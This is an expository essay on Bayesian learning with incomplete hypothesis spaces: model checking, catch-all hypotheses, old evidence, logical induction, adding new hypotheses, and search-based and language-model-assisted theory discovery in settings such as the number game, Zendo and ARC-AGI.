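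When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, a learner can become nearly certain of one of them instead of staying undecided. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* shows this with a fair coin and a learner who assumes it is biased toward heads or tails. Suppose she considers only the 30 and 70 percent coins from the earlier network example. A small surplus of heads or tails is enough to decide between them, so after 10,000 tosses there is a 96 percent chance that she gives more than 99 percent of her probability to one of them. If she keeps tossing, she may become just as certain of the other.

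Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that such a learner is also sure in advance that she will find the truth, because she assumes that one of her hypotheses is true (realizability). The harm from this assumption depends on what she wants to know. In the number game, the learner who settles on "square numbers" is right that the next number will be a square, but badly wrong about the chance that it will be odd.

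### Checking a model against the data

Statisticians look for such failures with a *posterior predictive check*. They use the fitted model to simulate many data sets and see whether the real data look typical of them.

The learner who became certain of "even numbers" after drawing 16, 4, 36 and 64 could simulate sets of four draws from the even numbers and count the squares in each. All four would be squares in only (5/50)⁴ of the simulations, or 1 in 10,000, which would give her good reason to doubt her model. But she would run this check only if she thought of squares. If she checked the average instead, her 30 would not look unusual, because about 8 percent of simulated sets average 30 or less.

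A check that doesn't depend on having a particular idea would be more useful to a machine. One such check compares the probability of the actual data with the probabilities the model gives to typical data. It fails here because "even numbers" gives every sequence of four even numbers the same probability.

Trying every possible pattern doesn't work either. Any four different even numbers appear together in 46 sets of five even numbers, and the chance that four draws would all land in a given one of those sets is 1 in 10,000. The result about squares is striking only because "square" is a natural pattern to look for, so the check, like a prior, relies on a judgement about which patterns are natural.

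Gelman and Shalizi argue that model checking is not part of Bayesian updating and is the more important part of learning from data. In the social sciences, they say, everyone agrees that all the models are false, so there is little point in calculating the probability that one of them is true. They distinguish the statistician from an imaginary "Bayesian agent" who is certain that one of the models under consideration is true. The agent works out what the model implies, and the statistician decides whether to keep it.

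In one study of American elections, the first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the model's predictions showed that this was wrong, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They then found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In another study, of how redrawing electoral districts affects party advantage, the standard model assumed a constant effect. A graph showed that this model didn't fit, and a better one showed that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one.

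In both cases, the researchers saw that the model was failing before they specified a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi think physics was in the same position around 1900, when several anomalies showed problems with Newtonian physics before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics. This seems right, and it shows an advantage of checking a model against data rather than against rival hypotheses. An astronomer with a prediction and a telescope can notice that a planet is in the wrong place without having another theory of gravity.

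### A Bayesian reply

In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, the psychologist Kruschke (2013) agrees that checks are necessary but argues that a check should end in Bayesian estimation of a larger model. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line to them. The curvature was visible in a graph, but a numerical check comparing the ends of the line with its middle gave a probability of 0.116, too high to reject the straight line by the usual standards.

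Kruschke then added a curvature term to the model and allowed for outliers. He estimated the new term at 0.23, with a 95 percent interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is strong evidence for a curve. He objects that analysts can keep inventing checks until a model they want to reject fails one, or stop at the first check passed by a model they like. With a larger model, the analyst states the suspected failure explicitly and estimates its size.

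He also suggests that noticing a pattern in a graph may itself be Bayesian, because some psychologists think that perception compares what we see with a vast library of possible patterns. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also defend a fully Bayesian approach to checking. They accept the criticism of the usual account but want to keep the relative probabilities of models without assuming that any of them is true.

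Kruschke's advice is good once someone has thought of curvature, but it doesn't explain how she thought of it. A mental library of patterns would be another hypothesis space, with its own omissions. Gelman and Shalizi don't explain this either. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), they imagine programming an artificial intelligence to do Bayesian data analysis. Inference would be no problem, and they can "just about imagine" a program that expands its models using an alphabet of parts. But they wonder how it could judge whether simulated data look like real data without a "homunculus" inside it looking at the graphs. They concede that Kruschke might be right that a program could do this in a Bayesian way.

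### Why a curious learner can miss its own mistake

An agent that chooses its own experiments has the further difficulty that it may never collect the data that would show that none of its hypotheses fits. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two experiments, each with some random noise.

According to the learner's theory, the first experiment measures an unknown quantity θ, and the second has an average result of exactly zero. The theory is right about the first experiment but wrong about the second, whose true average is some other number. At each step, the learner picks the experiment that she expects to give her the most information about θ. If *v* is the variance of her current posterior for θ, and σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected information from the first experiment is

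½ log(1 + v/σ²)

The expected information from measuring θ shrinks as she learns but never reaches zero. The second experiment's expected information is exactly zero, because her theory doesn't connect its result to θ. If *v* and σ² are equal at the start, her hundredth measurement of θ still has an expected information of about 0.007 bits, so she chooses it over the second experiment. She will measure θ more and more precisely without ever running the experiment that would refute her theory.

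The cautious agent in the betting game failed for a similar reason, but it was trying to avoid a trap. This learner risks nothing by running the second experiment and skips it only because she thinks she knows the result. Considering several theories doesn't help if they all omit the same mechanism, because they will then predict the same result for the experiment that matters.

The proof applies to a learner that looks one step ahead and values only information about θ. Occasional random experiments would eventually expose the error. Ma and colleagues' system includes some, but its main method is more selective.

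### A test that triggers revision

The system starts with a class of models, which are equations with adjustable parameters, and a grammar of permitted edits. An edit might add an interaction between two variables, an outside force, a delay, a hidden variable or a limit on how strongly something can respond. In each round, the system proposes an edit and an experiment that could show whether the edit is needed.

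It favours experiments whose results would be hard to explain with a single setting of the current class's parameters. Suppose a theory implies that two experiments have the same average result, but the true averages differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise. The learner can adjust the theory's parameter to fit the results of either experiment alone, but no setting fits both. If a fraction *w* of her measurements come from the first experiment, the average evidence per measurement against the theory is 2w(1 − w), which is zero when she runs only one experiment and highest when she divides her measurements equally.

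Before each experiment, the system commits itself to a prediction based on an edited model. It then calculates

E = (probability those predictions gave to the results) / (highest probability any model in the current class gives to the results)

If E reaches 40, the system rejects the current class. The denominator uses the best-fitting parameters, picked after the system has seen the results, while the numerator uses predictions made beforehand. This favors the current class, so if that class contains the truth, the chance that E will ever reach 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the system continues and however it chooses its experiments. The threshold rises to 120 for the next class and 240 for the one after, which keeps the total chance of rejecting a correct class below 5 percent.

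In the number game, suppose "even squares" occurs to the learner after the fourth draw. The four draws that suggested it don't count in the test. Each later draw of an even square has probability 1/5 under the new hypothesis and 1/50 under "even numbers", so it multiplies E by 10. Two such draws would take E to 100, and she would reject "even numbers".

This test falls between the two sides of the earlier dispute. It requires a rival prediction, as Kruschke would like, but the system can reject the current class without accepting the rival. The edit still needs support from further evidence. If no edit gets that support, the system reports that its library of edits is insufficient.

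Ma and colleagues tested the system on 400 simulated environments that it had not seen in training. The initial model of each environment lacked some mechanism, and the system could run up to 32 experiments to find it.

| Method | Hidden mechanism recovered | Experiments used | Models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and experiments chosen together | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |
| Same test, but edits and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
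| Larger fixed library of models | 77.0% | 26.8 | 422 |
| Experiments on which the candidates disagree | 57.75% | 28.7 | 41 |

The third row is the most relevant to listing everything in advance. The larger library required about nine times as many fitted models as the revising system and recovered fewer mechanisms. Choosing edits and experiments together helped most when experiments were scarce. With eight experiments, the system recovered 56 percent of the mechanisms, compared with 43 percent for the version that chose edits and experiments separately. When Ma and colleagues let the parameters change from one experiment to the next while scoring proposals, recovery with 32 experiments fell from 89.5 to 70.5 percent.

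In another 200 environments, no permitted edit could express the missing mechanism, such as an abrupt switch between two kinds of behaviour. The system correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88 percent of these cases and endorsed a false model in 5.5 percent. For the version that chose edits and experiments separately, the figures were 70 percent and 14 percent.

The 89.5 percent figure measures success at finding missing mechanisms that the grammar could already express, since the researchers built those environments from such mechanisms. The system also did better than its closest rival on equations from two public collections and in a set of simulated physics worlds, where it succeeded in 42 of 55 trials and the rival in 34. But neither system ever solved the world with extra dimensions. For a general learner, the 88 percent figure seems more important, because it shows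 that a machine can often detect that its whole language of models is inadequate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't then construct a new language.

### The catch-all hypothesis

A learner who suspects that her list of hypotheses is incomplete might add "none of the above". This *catch-all hypothesis* is true if any unlisted hypothesis is true. She can give it a probability of, say, 0.1 and divide the remaining 0.9 among the listed hypotheses.

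But to update by Bayes's rule, she needs the likelihood of the catch-all, which is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses it covers, weighted by their priors. She hasn't thought of those hypotheses, so she has neither the likelihoods nor the weights.

In the number game, the catch-all is "some other set". If that set is {4, 16, 36, 64}, the draws 16, 4, 36 and 64 have a probability of (1/4)⁴, or about 0.004. If the set doesn't contain 36, their probability is zero. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and "even numbers" keeps its 9-to-1 prior odds over "powers of two", the posterior of "even numbers" could be anything from 0.0003 to 1. This is why Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a catch-all is not "a small technical problem". The catch-all's unspecified likelihood enters the denominator of Bayes's rule, so it affects the posterior of every hypothesis.

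*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) follows the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, should have no numerical prior. Without that prior, the denominator in Bayes' theorem is unknown. It is the same for every listed hypothesis, so a learner can still say how much more probable one is than another, but not how probable any of them is.

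When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she can remove it from the catch-all and calculate its likelihood, but she still has to decide what prior it should have had. With a prior of 0.01, "even squares" rises to 0.99 after the four draws, while with a prior of one in a million it rises only to about 0.01. The toy grammar would have given "even squares" a prior automatically, but a learner's grammar gives no prior to a hypothesis it can't express. The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would get a smaller share of the catch-all's probability than the one before, until new theories had no real chance.

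### Evidence that is older than the theory

The learner thought of "even squares" after she had seen the draws. Scientists also often think of a theory after seeing the evidence, and the philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians cannot easily explain how evidence they already had supports a new theory.

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slightly with each orbit, and Newton's theory left 43 seconds of arc per century of this movement unexplained. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than 50 years when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts it. Physicists considered this strong evidence for the theory. But if E is already certain, then P(E) is 1 and so is P(E | H). Bayes's rule gives

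P(H | E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

The evidence doesn't change the probability of the theory at all.

One response is to ask what the learner's credences would have been if she hadn't known the evidence. This works well in the number game, where she can calculate the probability of the four draws under "even squares" as if she hadn't seen them. The answer is less clear for Einstein, who had used Mercury's orbit to test an earlier version of the theory. Nobody can say what he would have believed, or whether he would have had the same theory, if he had never heard of the problem.

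Daniel Garber proposed a different answer in 1983. Einstein already knew the orbit in 1915, but he learned a new logical fact, that general relativity *implies* the orbit. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.1 before anyone has done the calculation. If the theory is true, the calculation should give the observed 43 arcseconds. If the theory is false, the calculation could give many different answers, and she thinks the chance of 43 is 1 in 20. When the answer turns out to be 43, the probability of the theory rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.69.

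Garber's answer fits this case well, because the calculation was hard and its result surprised people. In *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), the philosopher Deborah Mayo instead argues that Mercury's orbit was good evidence precisely because people had known about it for so long and every previous attempt to explain it had been ad hoc. A Bayesian could partly accommodate this by saying that the failed attempts show how rarely a false theory gives the right answer without special adjustments.

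Wenmackers and Romeijn think Garber's approach leaves out an earlier step. The physicist in the example already had a credence in general relativity, but nobody had one before Einstein thought of the theory. Adding a theory to the list of hypotheses is a separate step from discovering what it implies, and a learner may have to do both.

### Credences about unproved mathematics

Garber's answer also conflicts with the ordinary laws of probability, which require *logical omniscience*, meaning that every logical truth has probability 1, even if nobody has proved it. If general relativity implies the orbit, an ideal Bayesian was certain of the implication from the start. Garber had to relax this requirement, which raises the question of how a learner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to logical claims.

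*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and improves these probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it using a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the algorithm's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

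Suppose the algorithm keeps pricing sentences of the form "this even number is the sum of two primes" at 50 cents, and the sentences all turn out to be true. A trader who buys one share of each new sentence will make 50 cents each time, so the trader's total profit will grow without limit. To prevent this, the algorithm must eventually price such sentences close to $1, even when it hasn't checked the number. If a sequence of sentences has no pattern that a fast method can find, the algorithm learns to use frequencies. For example, it would give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7.

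This standard is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, which a learner might need unlimited computation to meet. A logical inductor can lose some money to traders while it learns, and it only has to withstand trading strategies that run fast enough.

Logical induction therefore gives a principled meaning to the physicist's "1 in 20" before the calculation. But its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine whether 1 in 20 was a sensible credence on a particular day. Its formal language also stays fixed, so the theory applies to claims that a learner can already state but can't yet prove.

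### Making room for a new hypothesis

When a learner gives probability to a new hypothesis, she has to lower the probabilities of the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, which lowers them all in the same proportion. If "even squares" gets 0.01, "even numbers" goes from 0.9 to 0.891 and "powers of two" from 0.1 to 0.099, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. This reverses Bayes's rule, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

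When a researcher adds a model, the ratios between the existing models stay the same, so nobody has to repeat the earlier comparisons. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes this as a major benefit of the Bayesian approach. The statistician Dennis Lindley called adding a model in this way "extending the conversation".

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how plausible the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He suspects an affair and thinks it much less likely that the two are just good friends. Someone then suggests a possibility he hadn't considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This makes "just good friends" more plausible relative to an affair.

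A defender of the rule can reply that "just good friends" was too vague. If it meant "good friends who are not planning a party", its odds against an affair needn't change, and the party is a separate hypothesis that explains the visit well. This reply works for the birthday case, but not for every case. Thinking of "even squares" might remind the learner that her opponent likes exponents, which would make "powers of two" more plausible compared with "even numbers", though both are already precise. Keeping the old ratios is a reasonable default, but a learner can depart from it if the new idea bears on the old ones.

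Wenmackers and Romeijn build the same default into their *open-minded Bayesianism*. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. Starting from equal priors, she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But even if it is, the probability of five infections out of five was only 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. This prompts her to consider that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive.

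An open-minded Bayesian usually reasons "silently", conditioning every probability on the assumption that one of her current hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, she takes its prior from the catch-all, as if she had thought of it at the start. She then scales down the old priors in proportion and recalculates all the posteriors using the old evidence. With equal priors, "contaminated strips" is 3,125 times as probable as "careless kitchen". But if the inspector thinks that only one batch of strips in 10,000 is contaminated, the final probability of "contaminated strips" is 0.38, and "careless kitchen" remains the better explanation.

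Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that this approach never yields unconditional beliefs. The inspector knows what to believe if one of her three hypotheses is true, but not how likely it is that one of them is. That is a real drawback for someone who has to decide whether to close the restaurant. Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave open when the inspector should start looking for a new hypothesis, a question Ma and colleagues try to answer with their test.

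### Whether an open-minded learner still finds the truth

A standard Bayesian whose list of hypotheses contains the true one will eventually make predictions that match it. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show that this is still guaranteed if she adds hypotheses but eventually stops. If she keeps adding them forever, it is no longer guaranteed, even when the true hypothesis is already on the list.

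Hypotheses designed to fit the past can mislead the learner. Suppose a coin is fair, and "the coin is fair" has a prior of 0.5. After 30 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that makes those 30 results certain and gives the next toss a 75 percent chance of heads. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the 30 results had a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Even if the new hypothesis gets a prior of only one in a million, it will be about 2,000 times as probable as the true one, so the learner will expect heads. Later tosses will gradually discredit it, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis that fits the longer record perfectly, and the learner will be misled again.

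Limiting the total prior available for new hypotheses doesn't prevent this. Each new hypothesis might get half the prior of the one before, but the advantage of fitting the past perfectly doubles with every toss. A hypothesis added late enough can always overcome its small prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide restore the guarantee with a "forward-looking" rule. It keeps the limited reserve and gives a new hypothesis the same likelihood on past data as the learner's own predictions had at the time. The past data then count neither for nor against the new hypothesis, and only new evidence can raise its probability. The learner's predictions for the next observation again converge on the true probabilities once the true hypothesis has been proposed.

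In the number game, "even squares" would enter after the fourth draw with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.99. Two more even squares would raise it to 0.50, and four to 0.99. Ma and colleagues' test imposes a similar delay because it ignores the data that prompted an edit. The delay matters little when more draws are easy to get. But the rule also prevents Mercury's orbit from counting in favour of general relativity, and the inspector's five positive tests from counting in favour of contaminated strips.

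The universal prior penalizes longer programs, which offers a way to use old evidence without being misled by it. Storing 30 coin tosses in a hypothesis lowers its prior probability by a factor of about 2³⁰, which cancels its advantage in fitting them. General relativity has no such penalty, because Einstein didn't have to add the 43 arcseconds to its equations. This solution only works if the learner chose her language before she saw the data. If a new hypothesis needs a concept that the language lacks, she has to judge how much the old evidence should count or wait for new evidence. Physicists did both with general relativity, counting Mercury's orbit in its favour and also sending expeditions to photograph the eclipse of 1919.

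## Searching for new theories

The learner in the number game thought of "even squares" after her fourth draw, but nothing so far explains how. The usual Bayesian answer is that a grammar defines the theories she could form, and a search procedure proposes a few of them, scores each by its prior times its likelihood, and keeps those that score well. She never has to check every possible theory, so a real machine can use the method.

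### One round of a random search

Many of these models use a method called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The learner holds one theory at a time. In each round she proposes a change to a randomly chosen part of it, then either switches to the new version or keeps the old one.

Take the toy grammar again, which writes "even", "square" or "power of two above 1" with probability 0.3 each and "A and B" with probability 0.1. The draws are 16, 4, 36 and 64, and the learner currently holds "even". To edit it, she picks one part of the expression at random, deletes it and lets the grammar write a replacement. "Even" has only one part, so the grammar writes a whole new expression. The chance that it writes "even and square" is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.009. If it does, she accepts the change with probability

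min(1, [P(new | E) / P(old | E)] × [Q(old | new) / Q(new | old)])

Here Q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new theory from the old one. The second ratio corrects for edits that are more likely in one direction than the other. "Even and square" has three parts: the whole phrase and the two concepts in it. To get back to "even", she would have to pick the whole phrase and then write "even". The chance of that is 1/3 × 0.3, or 0.1.

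| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of priors | 0.009 / 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Ratio of likelihoods | (1/5)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ | 10,000 |
| Ratio of proposal chances | 0.1 / 0.009 | 11.1 |
| Product | | 3,333 |

The product is above 1, so she is certain to accept the edit. She would accept the reverse edit only once in 3,333 times. P(E) cancels out of the comparison, so she never has to compute the sum over all hypotheses that makes exact updating infeasible. If she continues long enough, the share of rounds she spends on each expression approaches its posterior probability.

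She sometimes accepts changes that don't help. "Even and even" fits the draws as well as "even" but has a lower prior, and the formula gives it a one-in-three chance of being accepted. Accepting such changes lets the search leave a theory that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Designers often make these changes less likely over time by raising the product to a growing power, which is called *annealing*. At the fifth power, a chance of 1/3 becomes 0.004.

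Bayes's rule made it certain that the proposal would be accepted once it was made, but played no part in generating it. If "square and even" also counts, the right edit comes up about once in 56 rounds while she holds "even". A particular expression with four concepts would come up about once in 120,000 rounds, unless some of the steps towards it also improve the score.

### Laws and concepts learned together

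Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, applied this method to the theories that children form about everyday things. For example, a child might find that some pairs of identical-looking metal objects pull or push each other. She can't see which objects are magnets, and "magnet" has no meaning for her apart from laws about how magnets behave. Yet she seems to need the concept of a magnet to state those laws.

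The model gets around this by using blank symbols. An outer search edits the laws and might produce "anything that is *f* interacts with anything that is *g*", where *f* and *g* mean nothing yet. An inner search then tries different ways of sorting the objects into *f* and *g* to find the one that best fits the observed interactions. If the law is useful, the outer search tends to keep it, and *f* and *g* come to stand for magnets and magnetic objects.

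The main test had three magnets, five magnetic objects (which interact only with magnets), and two objects that interact with nothing. The learner found the correct theory or an equivalent one in 50 of 70 runs of 1,600 rounds each, and part of it in the rest. Most often, it first put the magnets and magnetic objects in a single class, and later split the class in two. The single-class theory predicts that 28 pairs will interact, when only 18 do. When there were only a few magnetic objects, the learner kept the single class in most runs. This is reasonable, because with two magnetic objects the single-class theory makes just one wrong prediction.

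A second test used facts about categories, such as that a canary is a bird and that birds have wings. The model had to find two laws, that the "is a" relation is transitive and that members of a category inherit its properties. It found both in 52 of 60 runs and one in the other eight. Individual runs stayed on one theory for a long time and then jumped to a much better one, while the average across runs improved smoothly.

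These successes depended on help with the proposals. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) points out that this kind of search needs extra guidance because the space of possible rule sets is enormous and the search moves only locally. Ullman and colleagues supplied a list of law templates. One template, "X has some relation to Y if X has a relation to Z and Z has a relation to Y", covers both laws about categories, and the magnet laws are direct instances of other templates. The learner therefore had to choose and fill in templates, but it didn't have to invent a new form of law.

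### Programs for characters and lists

Theories can also be programs. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a model tested on a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model represents each character as a simple program for producing it, and uses a Bayesian criterion to search for the programs that best explain an image. Lake and colleagues report that, after one example of a new character, the model recognised further examples as well as people did and better than the deep learning methods of the time.

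The model could also draw new examples of a character, new characters to suit an unfamiliar alphabet, and characters from scratch. In many of the tests, judges could not tell its drawings from people's. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) attributes these abilities partly to building characters out of reusable parts and partly to *learning to learn*, meaning that experience with earlier characters makes new ones easier to learn. Nobody had drawn the new characters before, but they are inventions only in a modest sense, because the model could produce nothing except characters.

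In 2024 Joshua Rule and colleagues published a harder test. They asked people to work out 250 rules for turning one list into another, each from a series of examples. They also built a model with its own programming language and a set of high-level search moves, which they applied only to the 100 easier rules. The model examined up to 500,000 programs after each new example.

People presumably consider far fewer rules. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) instead used the language model GPT-4 to propose them. Each proposal pairs an English description with a program. Shorter descriptions get higher priors, and running the program on the examples gives the likelihood. With five proposals per example, the resulting model predicted which rules people would find hard much better than the earlier model did with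 500,000. GPT-4 alone neither solved the problems nor matched the human results.

Five proposals are enough only because GPT-4 had already trained on a vast amount of human writing. A child manages without all that text, which complicates the comparison with people.

### Do people search like this?

An exact Bayesian who treats examples as independent draws reaches the same posterior whatever their order, but people often don't. Pratiksha Thaker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman showed people seven examples of a number category in one of two orders. Those who began with 30, 31 and 33 settled on something like "numbers around 30" and kept that idea when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. Those who saw 31 sixth had already settled on multiples of three and ignored it. People clung to their first idea more strongly when they had to hold three other numbers in memory during the task.

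A search with few hypotheses behaves this way because it revises the ideas it already has and may never try the better one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect with a model that keeps up to 70 rules at a time, and imitated the memory task by cutting that limit to 20. They found something similar in data from Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured pieces and learning whether each one follows it. More computation brought the model closer to people's answers up to a point, then made the match worse.

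This is good evidence that people consider few hypotheses and revise them as they go, but it doesn't establish that they make random edits. Ullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Laura Schulz and colleagues in which young children watched blocks make different noises when they touched, and correctly inferred that there were three hidden kinds of block. The experiment shows that children can find laws and kinds together, but not how they do it. Ullman and colleagues describe children and scientists as more deliberate explorers than their algorithm. In *Unit 3 Debate*, Ullman and Schulz later argued over how much of a role to give random search and how much to goal-directed thinking.

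One way to test the idea would be to give children more time with the same evidence. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from the extra time, but a learner who searches for theories might find a better one. In 2012, Ullman and colleagues wrote that such an experiment was under way.

People also abandon good theories too readily. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a game whose hidden rule was "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid". One player had nearly found the rule by the seventh guess, then saw a counterexample and moved further from it with each revision. An AI player did the same.

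### Language models that propose, and Bayes's rule that scores

ZendoWorld, released in July 2026, is a computer version of Zendo with 22 hidden rules. A player starts with one scene that follows the rule and one that doesn't, then builds new scenes and predicts whether each will follow it. After a correct prediction, the player can guess the rule, and if the guess is wrong, they are shown a counterexample. The game ends when the player finds the exact rule or has seen 30 scenes.

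The Bayesian agent in the study keeps 25 candidate rules in English. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes the rules and translates them into code, and the agent weights them by how well they fit the scenes so far. After each scene, the language model rewrites the worst rules. The agent chooses its next scene from ten candidates by calculating which should be most informative. The "hand-made language" player in the table searches for programs in a formal language designed for the game, using a vision system trained on the game's scenes.

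| Player | Won, from images | Won, from written descriptions | Correct predictions, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in a hand-made language | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.2% |
| People (six of the games) | 73.3% | – | 53.9% |
| Language model alone | 44.5% | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| Search with concepts the model names | 18.2% | 48.5% | 66.6% |
| Bayesian agent | 13.6% | 24.2% | 75.2% |

The Bayesian agent made the most accurate predictions but won least often. This is partly because a weighted vote among 25 rules can be right about most scenes even when every rule is wrong. The agent may also have had easier scenes to predict. Each player predicts the scenes it has built itself, and the Bayesian agent's scenes became uninformative after about ten examples. If it kept building scenes like its earlier ones, they would have been easy to predict.

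The Bayesian agent scores far below the winning program, even when both receive written descriptions, mainly because the two have different candidate rules to score, not because of Bayes's rule. The winning program goes through rules in order of prior probability and takes the first that fits every scene. A Bayesian would choose the same rule if the labels contained no errors, so the two agents score rules in much the same way. The Bayesian agent won only games with simple rules about one attribute or a count, and never found "an even number of pieces", which the language model on its own usually did. This may be partly because the Bayesian agent's opening prompts ask about colours, shapes, positions and contacts but not about the total number of pieces.

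Its choice of experiments had the same weakness. Like Ma and colleagues' curious learner, it gave no value to a scene for which all its rules made the same prediction, and random scenes were more informative than the ones it chose. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might well propose better rules.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the language model for a narrower task. The system, released in August, keeps a pool of scientific models, each a set of equations, and fits their parameters numerically. It weights the models by an approximation to Bayes's rule and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It uses the language model to propose new equations only when the best model in the pool predicts the data badly.

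One of Murphy's tests uses 57 simulated chemical reactions. The system starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. Its initial pool of candidate laws contains nine standard rate laws and up to 12 proposals from the language model. In one run, a poor fit triggered new proposals after the sixth measurement and again after the fifteenth. The second of these batches included a law that sharply reduced the error, and the system then selected it using Bayes's rule.

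Overall, the system needed fewer experiments than a rival that combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations. The comparison covers 115 of 171 attempted runs, the ones where Murphy could score a version of the rival at every stage. An error under 0.05 counts as a pass. On a reaction that depends on temperature and an inhibitor, the system's error after 15 measurements was 0.033 and the rival's was 0.750, but the system's equation was the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. On another reaction, whose rate follows a simple power of the concentration, the system chose a curve that levels off and failed with an error of 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018.

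Murphy also gave a language model the data the system had collected and asked it to predict new results directly. The language model did worse than the system, both on the reactions and in tests with simulated diabetes patients and nerve cells. The system's explicit models and numerical fitting therefore improved its predictions beyond what well-chosen experiments alone provided, though they also used extra computation.

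In the nerve-cell test, several versions of the system used the same proposed models and data, which further isolates the effect of the scoring. Versions whose likelihood allowed for random changes inside the cell did far better than those that treated the cell as deterministic. For one cell, the error was 0.38 when the likelihood allowed for these changes and 7.41 when it did not. Approximating Bayes's rule more carefully mattered much less than getting the likelihood right.

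These scores all evaluate forecasts. Murphy doesn't require the system to recover the true mechanism, since different mechanisms can make similar predictions. By that standard, the Bayesian agent in ZendoWorld would have looked like a success.

### Searching without a neural network

AlexNot (2026) has no language model to propose theories. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built it for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a transformation, which the solver must then apply to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, removed tasks vulnerable to brute-force search and checked that at least two people could solve each of the others.

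AlexNot evolves a population of programs and favours those that compress the examples best. This is close to Bayesian scoring, because stating a theory and then the data takes −log₂(prior × likelihood) bits. In the number game, stating the theory and the four draws takes 24.3 bits for "even" and 16.1 for "even and square". Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide which programs AlexNot proposes.

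The system solved 16 of the 120 public tasks (13.33 percent) at $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the top three scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those scores come from a different, private set. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that led the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. That is now far below the best results on such puzzles. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December 2026 with 91.25 percent on a hidden set of grid tasks.

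Program search with a compression score can make some progress on unfamiliar problems without a neural network and with very little compute. It makes much more progress with a better source of candidate programs.

Good proposals may make explicit Bayesian weights unnecessary. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have language models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far and revise it. This procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from about 13 percent to 95 percent. Proposing and testing explicit theories clearly helped, but it is an open question whether weighting them by probability would add anything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September a newer model had scored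 62.7 percent on a less public set with only a standard arrangement for keeping notes.

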